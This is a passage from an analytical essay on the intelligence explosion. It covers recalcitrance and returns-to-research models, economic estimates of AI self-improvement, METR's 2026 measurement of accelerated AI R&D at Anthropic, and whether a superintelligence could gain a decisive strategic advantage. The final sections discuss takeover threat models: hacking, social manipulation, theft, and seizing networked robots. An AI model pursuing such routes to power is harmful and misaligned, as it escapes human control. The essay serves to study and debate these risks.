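The hyperbolic case is Bostrom's own, and it reproduces the figures that Thorstad reports from his book, which are 7.5 months for the first doubling, 17.9 for a thousandfold rise and 18 to reach infinity. The exact time for the thousandfold rise is 17.97 months, so Bostrom's figures are right apart from rounding. He makes a slip in wording when he says that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits of computing, since recalcitrance is falling in this scenario.

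The three cases look fairly similar at first. The first doubling takes only about twice as long in the slowest case as in the fastest, a difference that poor measurements could easily hide. By the second doubling the ratio is about eight to one. Early observations of AI improving itself may therefore be little help in telling which curve it is following.

The shape of the curve also doesn't determine the speed of a takeoff by itself. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. By this standard his own example is only moderate. But if machines carried out every part of the research a thousand times faster, *k* would be a thousand times larger and every time in the table would be a thousand times shorter. A thousandfold rise would then take about five days with constant recalcitrance, and about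 two years even with rising recalcitrance. A critic of fast takeoff therefore has to argue about the pace of research as well as its difficulty. For instance, experiments and factories may not speed up along with the thinking.

### When progress accelerates

Economists who study research often measure difficulty per doubling rather than per unit. Suppose each doubling of AI capability multiplies research output by 2^λ and makes the next doubling 2^β times harder. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get faster only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, each doubling takes longer than the last.

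This example assumes that λ = 1, so doubling capability doubles research output, and that the first doubling takes a year. If β = 0.8, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold rise, take 5.8 years, and capability becomes infinite in the model after about 7.7 years. If β = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about 75 years, including nearly 23 for the tenth.

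This version shows that "research gets harder" can mean that each unit of progress gets harder or that each doubling does. In Bostrom's units, going from 1 to 2 takes one unit of progress and going from 2 to 4 takes two. Constant recalcitrance therefore makes each doubling twice as hard as the last, which is β = 1. With λ = 1, the three rows of the table correspond to β = 0, 1 and 2. An explosion requires only that the difficulty of each doubling grow more slowly than the AI's contribution, so it can happen even if research gets harder. Evidence that good ideas are getting harder to find shows that β is above zero, but to rule out an explosion, a critic must also show that β is at least as large as λ.

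The value of λ is just as uncertain. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant compares hiring more engineers with copying an excellent one called Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original, so the participant expects output to rise roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The other participant agrees for the first few copies but expects diminishing returns after that. This objection is reasonable because identical researchers can duplicate each other's work or wait for the same result.

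Growth can also be dangerously fast without lasting long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. A temporary burst of growth would be enough, so evidence that growth must eventually slow does little to rule this out.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

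In *The Singularity*, Chalmers bases the explosion on his proportionality thesis, which says that when designers become more intelligent, their skill at designing intelligent machines always rises in proportion. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent again. After 73 such generations, machines are a thousand times as intelligent as the people who built the first one. Growth is exponential if every generation takes the same time, and faster than exponential if later generations take less.

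Chalmers recognized that the thesis might be false. In one of his examples, the gain in intelligence falls from 10% to 5% in the next generation, then to 2.5%, and so on. No machine would then be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers, however many generations followed. He also allowed that more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

His evidence for the thesis is brief. He observes that Alan Turing, one of the inventors of the computer, had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He concludes that a small difference in design ability can make a large difference in what gets designed.

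Thorstad objects that a single data point cannot establish a lasting trend. This one also comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that research was very productive then and still expect the returns to fall later. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. He says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent machines.

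The objection about the single data point succeeds, because the Turing example gives no reason to think that proportionality would hold through dozens of generations. The objection about design is less damaging. An explosion requires only that better designers produce still better designers, so Chalmers can restate the thesis without mentioning intelligence. Thorstad replies that the example then fails in two other ways. Turing's achievements suggest that the gap in design ability was large, not small, and it isn't clear that the machines Turing designed could design anything. These objections remove the main evidence for the thesis but do not show that it is false.

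### Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance

Bostrom gives more detailed reasons than Chalmers. He argues that improving a machine could become unusually easy just after it reaches the human level, even if getting there was hard. One route to that level is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Building the first emulation would require huge advances in scanning, but programmers could then quickly make it more efficient or add emulations of people with other talents. A machine that learned to read as well as a person could also learn the contents of a library in weeks. And a company with human-level software could buy more computers and run more copies of it.

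Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but says they don't support an explosion. Bostrom himself expects emulations to become harder to improve once the easy improvements are done. Humanity already has the contents of its libraries, and that knowledge has helped it only to a limited extent. Computing hardware has improved enormously for decades without making computers astronomically intelligent. A commenter in a LessWrong reading group on the chapter, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, argues that spare hardware and unread text can each boost progress only once, and that AI developers had probably used up both already. The point about text is even stronger for today's language models, which learn from much of the internet long before they reach the human level in every field.

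Two of Bostrom's other suggestions concern sudden jumps. Programmers might be missing a single insight, and finding it could take a machine from below the human level to far above it. Or a machine might have one part that uses specialized tricks and another that reasons generally. While the general part is weaker, improving it makes no visible difference. Once it overtakes the specialized part, the whole system starts to improve at the general part's pace. Thorstad dismisses both suggestions as restatements of the hope for an explosion, with no evidence that either will happen. The two-part example does explain why outsiders might be surprised by a visible jump, but the general part improves no faster after overtaking the specialized part than it did before.

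These are reasons to expect a burst of progress near the human level. To illustrate hyperbolic growth, Bostrom needs recalcitrance to keep falling, so he appeals to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that constant effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, roughly the historical rate once software improvements are included. Recalcitrance is then 1/*I*.

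Thorstad disputes both assumptions. Research effort did not stay constant. By 2014, each doubling of chip capacity took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Intelligence also did not rise in proportion to hardware. The most advanced chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

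The figure for research effort weakens the model less than he thinks. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising, but recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of improvement, and a doubling in 2014 added vastly more transistors than one in 1971. An eighteenfold increase in effort over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the last, so β is about 0.2. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, and machines did the research, growth would still be hyperbolic. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the effort behind Moore's law has grown, but thinks that software improvements may compensate.

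Thorstad's stronger objection is therefore the one about intelligence and hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, and each doubling is harder than the last, growth through hardware eventually slows. But whether the amount is fixed depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings are designed so that a lead of 400 points gives expected scores of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points about a hundred to one, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a machine has become at AI research, which is the ability that matters here. Chess ratings therefore can't establish that recalcitrance would rise, though Bostrom hasn't shown that it would keep falling either. He allows that a slow takeoff is possible.

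### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky (2013) gives the fullest defence of an intelligence explosion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks what returns a machine would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent, and illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Because that number was above one, the reaction sustained itself. It took two minutes to double because some of the neutrons emerged late. If every neutron had emerged immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

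A machine's returns could similarly fall below one, slightly above it or far above it. If they are below one, improvements die out because each takes more intelligence to make than it adds. If they are slightly above one, AI speeds up the world economy, but people have some time to react. If they are far above one and reinvestment is quick, a single system gets far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky considers the last outcome the most likely and gives several arguments for it.

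One argument applies Moore's law to the researchers themselves. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and machines running on those computers then take over the research. The next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months. This is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0. The result differs from Bostrom's 18 months because his model starts with outside help and lets the researchers speed up continuously. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the exact figure, but he argues that research should go considerably faster once the researchers themselves speed up. It would be an odd coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just when AI took over. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it does not show how long it would last.

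He expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion operations per second and had a chess rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 on a computer that performed 2.4 billion operations per second. He also thinks computing power is better used for faster or better-designed minds than for extra copies of a mind, because many steps in research have to happen in order. If he is right, diminishing returns to copies of Ava would not settle the value of λ.

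Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the apelike *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign of sharply diminishing returns. Human brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though they use about a fifth of the body's energy and better brain designs could have allowed a smaller brain with the same abilities. This suggests that extra intelligence was still worth the energy. Evolution made these gains through random mutation, and he expects researchers who can deliberately redesign their own minds to do far better.

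The fossil record covers several million years, so it is better evidence of a trend than the single case of Turing. But it ends at the human level, and an explosion depends on what happens above that level. Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could have offset rising difficulty. He also accepts that what is hard for evolution almost certainly differs from what is hard for engineers. The evidence counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more resources, but it does not give values for λ and β in AI research.

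The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's best-known opponent in this debate, extrapolates from measured economic history. Farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, and Hanson expects machine intelligence to do so again, cutting the world economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to between a month and a year. He expects this growth to come from a whole economy of copied human minds, with no single machine far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky answers that past growth rates all depended on human brains that stayed much the same, so they may not hold once those brains improve. He adds that the choice of history is arbitrary, since Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil compares it with Moore's law, and some sceptics compare it with failed prophecies of a new world. Hanson replies that abstractions such as the returns on reinvested intelligence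 are easy to invent and hard to test, and that they should prove useful on familiar problems before anyone relies on them for unfamiliar ones.

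## Limits on self-improvement and measurements of its speed

Hanson's complaint that returns on reinvested intelligence are hard to test has weakened somewhat since 2013. Economists have estimated several of the relevant quantities, and in 2026 an AI company let outsiders measure how fast its models were improving. The estimates are rough and some contradict each other, but they show where limits on self-improvement would have to apply.

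### Ideas get harder to find

The standard evidence for diminishing returns is that sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The figure comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity had also fallen in other industries, including agriculture.

An eighteenfold rise in effort over 43 years is growth of about 7% a year. An industry that has to train people can't increase its research effort much faster than that for long. A company that runs AI researchers on its own computers could, because every improvement in its software lets the same chips do more research. The history of Moore's law shows that progress slows when the research workforce stays the same size, but not what happens when research enlarges the workforce.

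Software is the most likely place for such a loop, since nobody has to build a factory to use a better algorithm. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. They report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months, much faster than Moore's law.

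Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asked in 2025 whether this progress could sustain itself once AI does the research. Their answer depends on λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If it is above one, automated research accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's work, and a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and others, as evidence that software progress would not accelerate on its own with a fixed human workforce. The two positions are compatible because the historical record contains almost no research by AI. The case for a software explosion therefore rests on a feedback loop that had barely begun when economists collected the data.

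### The slowest part of the process

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes another limit on the speed of self-improvement. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose AI speeds up nine-tenths of research. If that part goes ten times faster, research as a whole goes 5.3 times faster. If it goes a hundred times faster, research goes 9.2 times faster, and the overall speed-up can't exceed ten because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. For example, a ten-week project that includes a week of waiting for a test result will still take at least a week, however fast the other work becomes.

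The arithmetic is correct, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of research into a year. The tenth of the work that limits the speedup may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology yields more AI research from each unit of computing power and reduces the share of tasks that need a person. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Critics who rely on this limit therefore have to name a part of research that AI will not take over.

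Experiments are the strongest candidate for a limit on self-improvement, but the model excludes them by design. It covers only the replacement of human thinking by machine thinking, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power would halt self-improvement.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a thousand times as many researchers had to share the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting. Or they might choose their experiments more carefully and learn as much from fewer of them.

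In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative prices change. If σ is above one, research labour can stand in for computing power, and an explosion through software alone is possible as long as λ exceeds β. If σ is below one, the fixed supply of chips limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier even without any extra effort, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

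They used 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. When they measured computing in raw units, σ was 2.58, so labour and computing looked like easy substitutes. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest current models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

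The two results disagree because the price of computing and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computing became much cheaper, and the labs shifted their spending towards it, as companies do when one input can replace another. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. On that measure, the labs shifted their spending towards the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that labor couldn't replace it.

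Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate is also doubtful, because if raw computing were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate unchanged, but it changed completely.

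The underlying question is whether results from small models carry over to large ones. If researchers could always extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand times as many, but the condition for an intelligence explosion would stay the same. AI that kept getting better at extrapolating, however, would ease the bottleneck.

Experiments also take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models an agent that chooses which hypothesis to test next. The agent picks the best one available with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random. If nearly all hypotheses are worthless, a perfect chooser progresses ten times as fast as one with *q* = 0.1, however hard the problem is. In simulations, the perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test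 took a hundred times as long.

The tenfold cap follows from how Luuk represents intelligence. His agents differ only in how often they choose well, whereas better scientists also design quicker tests, learn more from each result and run several at once. The time a test takes still limits anyone who has to wait for cells to grow or a factory to open. Luuk accepts that this limit is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is largely digital, so the limit applies less to the improvement of AI than to what AI could then do in biology or manufacturing.

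Energy and chips limit how fast the supply of computing can grow. Physics sets a minimum energy for each irreversible step of a computation, but current chips use far more, so shortages of power stations, factories and money will limit growth long before physics does. Cunningham and colleagues observe that progress in algorithms has so far depended on continued growth in computing, which a shortage of power or capital could slow. Prices give some sign of scarcity. The cost of computing has historically fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that it had risen by 30% in four months. One would expect prices to rise if AI labour were becoming more valuable, but higher prices also make every experiment more expensive.

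### Linear gains and compounding returns

Thorstad's observation that exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains in performance also applies to language models, whose prediction errors fall as a small power of the computing used to train them. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error would take about a million times as much computing.

But linear gains don't rule out an explosion, because a fixed gain in a score can have a compounding effect on research. Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate on this effect. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, and ask how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research.

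Their model has two feedback loops. Each advance in software usually makes the next one harder to find, but it also makes AI models more capable, and those models help with the search. If a 1% rise in software efficiency increases the amount of further progress by more than 1% through both loops together, the acceleration sustains itself without growth in staff or computing power. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and below that it gradually slows.

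They calculate that the loops are strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration if a one-point rise in the index makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold gain in productivity and 9% to a gain of 2.4 times. By this reckoning, AI was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. But the return was rising, and the 9% is a rough calculation based on how much engineers said AI helped them, so a modest error could mean the true figure is above 15%.

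### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the evaluator whose measurements the Wharton team used, made the most direct attempt to observe the loop. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

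METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The assessment also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

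The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

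Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes the single-jump explanation much harder to defend.

Showing that AI caused the acceleration is harder. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and it attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress even if no AI helped design it. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training.

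Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR later "confidently" ruled out growth in training computing as an explanation for the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had limited access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

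There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, since even the lowest estimate is above one, but weaker evidence for how much. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The measurement covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work, such as choosing a research direction, may have been slower.

### How much AI helps researchers

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) goes through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

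1. Capability grows through more training computing and better software. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. Better software takes both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, progress rises only with the square root of labour. Software progress that is two to three times as fast then needs four to nine times the labour.
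3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising. After several months, Cotra puts the necessary gain at roughly ten times.

This matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Such reports have a poor record, so the match is weaker evidence than it may seem. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. After Mythos, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated the real gain at about 1.6 times. Todd calculates that a gain of that size would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because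 of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but under standard economic models Kwa finds that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a machine writes it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

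METR's finding also bears on Whitfill and Wu's unresolved question. If extra research labour were useless without extra full-scale experiments, AI researchers could not have doubled the pace of progress. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but a bigger budget for experiments might still explain part of the change. The result is evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but milder forms remain possible.

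### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

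METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of mid-July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met that threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

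Anthropic's policy requires only an expectation, so the company was following its own rule. But its statement is partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's measurement. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic's observed progress had already crossed the threshold.

### A claim that self-improvement had never happened

A year earlier, a critic could still argue that there was nothing to measure. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper. No system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Experiments aimed at it had produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and people had designed every major advance in AI architecture.

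Part of this remains true. No publicly known system improves itself without people, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers told METR about signs that this might change soon.

El Louadi's broader conclusion, that AI progress depends entirely on resources under human control and shows no sign of speeding itself up, no longer holds. It was slightly too strong even when it was published. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that had found algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This one-off saving is trivial, but it is a case of AI improving AI. If METR is even roughly right, AI was contributing substantially to its own development within a year of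 El Louadi's paper.

The sixty years are also weaker evidence than they seem, because for most of that time no machine could do AI research, so the hypothesis could not be tested.

El Louadi's two graphs also have problems. One shows a smooth line of progress with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated it from the growth of computing used for training, using the known relationship between computing and prediction error, rather than from test results. The line would stay smooth even if AI had begun to invent better algorithms very quickly, because the calculation does not account for them.

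The other graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. No score can exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach it. Halving a model's errors adds 25 points if it starts at 50%, but only four if it starts at 92%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, scores were still rising steeply in 2026.

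The rise in spending is better evidence that research is getting harder. But it doesn't follow that costs would fall during an explosion, as El Louadi infers, because rising difficulty rules out an explosion only if β is at least as large as λ.

### Why doubling the speed is not an explosion

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If the gain stays at 20, progress is faster but still linear, and the company will reach any given level sooner. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising, to 40 points a year and then 80, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

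METR compared the slopes before and after October 2025, but a single change of slope is compatible with all three outcomes in the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Below the model's threshold, a useful new tool can still double the pace of progress until the easier discoveries run out. At the threshold, growth settles into a steady exponential. Above it, the acceleration sustains itself, though it may weaken later if experiments, data or human labour become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a model in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, so even a self-sustaining acceleration does not qualify.

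Even maintaining the doubled pace would be informative, as Cotra's third step implies. Research keeps getting harder and the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more each year to keep progress twice as fast. If Anthropic did this for several years without faster growth in computing, that would be good evidence of a working feedback loop, though not of one strong enough to speed up progress further.

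Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement. But a single doubling can't show whether the acceleration compounds. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Informed forecasts have also recently been too low. For example, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

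If the pace of improvement doubled again, in clearly less time than the first doubling took and without faster growth in staff or computing, that would be strong evidence that the process was sustaining itself. The evidence would be stronger if the second doubling appeared at several companies and on tasks that no program can grade. If Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice the old rate in late 2027, the events of 2026 would look more like the arrival of a powerful research tool than a self-sustaining process.

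## Whether superintelligence would have the power to destroy humanity

An AI that outperformed people at virtually every mental task would still start out as a program on other people's computers, and it would need people to supply electricity, chips and repairs. The third step of the argument holds that it could nonetheless gain enough resources to defeat any person or institution that opposed it. Someone can accept that machines will soon be far more intelligent than people and still reject this step.

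### From a fast takeoff to control of the world

Bostrom's version of this step depends on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. As Thorstad reconstructs the argument, a takeoff lasting days or months probably leaves one project far ahead of the rest. That project's superintelligence then uses "cognitive superpowers" to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. These superpowers are self-improvement, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity.

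The route involves four inferences, and each needs its own assumptions.

1. A fast takeoff puts one project far ahead. This assumes that the takeoff is shorter than the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, and that the rival can't catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work.
2. A large lead in intelligence brings the superpowers. This assumes that extra intelligence keeps paying off in hacking, persuasion and invention far above the human level.
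3. The superpowers bring a decisive strategic advantage. This assumes that the system can turn its plans into money, weapons or followers before anyone stops it.
4. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage forms a singleton. This assumes that it wants to, which depends on its goals.

Bostrom's first inference depends on capability growing quickly. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and capability grows exponentially. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 64, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million. Nobody knows what ratio would be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world.

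### Intelligence and power

In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski argues that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring power over less intelligent creatures. Stephen Hawking was much more intelligent than a cat, but he couldn't have made one get into its carrier if it didn't want to. Einstein could have used his hands, but he would have had to rely on force and might still have failed. Cegłowski also cites the Australian army's 1932 campaign against emus that were damaging farms. The soldiers had machine guns, but the birds scattered and the army gave up.

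These examples show that a clever individual can lose a particular contest, but they are weaker evidence of what intelligent beings can achieve with tools, organization and time. People get cats into carriers every day. Two years after the army's failure, Australian hunters claimed bounties on more than 57,000 emus in six months. The smaller emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island had already died out in the nineteenth century, after European settlers arrived. But for most of their history, people with brains like ours had little more power over nature than other large animals. They became powerful by accumulating knowledge and building institutions. A superintelligence could read the knowledge, but it would have to gain control of the institutions and machines.

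The distinction between intelligence and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded thinking about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In their view, people are powerful because they have mastered tools, and AI is another tool, so improvements in AI can also make people more capable.

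Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations then have to change how they work. Each stage can move only so fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

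Slow adoption limits what AI does with permission. A hospital has to wait for regulators and insurers before it uses AI, but an AI system that broke into computers or stole money would not need their approval. But it could reach only machines that people had already connected to networks, so slow adoption also leaves fewer factories, vehicles and weapons within its reach. That protection weakens as connected machines spread. RAND, an American research organization, has warned that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving AI-enabled adversaries.

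Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that bear on Bostrom's superpowers. They expected AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The tie between professional forecasters and bots in summer 2026 is consistent with their first prediction so far. Even human-level persuasion could be dangerous, because an AI could try a competent fraudster's methods on millions of people at once.

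oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that effects can arrive gradually at first without being continuous with those of past technologies. The objection is sound, since an early record of slow adoption doesn't show how a much more capable system would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic therefore make their position somewhat less secure, but a faster rate of progress inside one company doesn't test their claim about limits outside it.

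### Experiments and rivals

The need for experiments, which Pinker stresses, would slow a secret weapons programme more than it slows AI research. The usual reply is that a better scientist needs fewer experiments. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-modelling system, which surpassed the best human scientists by training on public data. But those data came from decades of laboratory work. Where nobody had done such work, and theory was too weak to replace it, a superintelligence would have to run its own experiments, which would take time and might attract attention.

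LeCun argues that a rogue system would also have to deal with other AI systems. If people built a second system solely to disable the first and gave it the same computing power, he expects the specialized system to win, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. The two systems would not have equal resources in a fast takeoff. Equal resources are more plausible in a slow takeoff, and LeCun's argument is then a serious objection to the idea that a single system could take control of the world.

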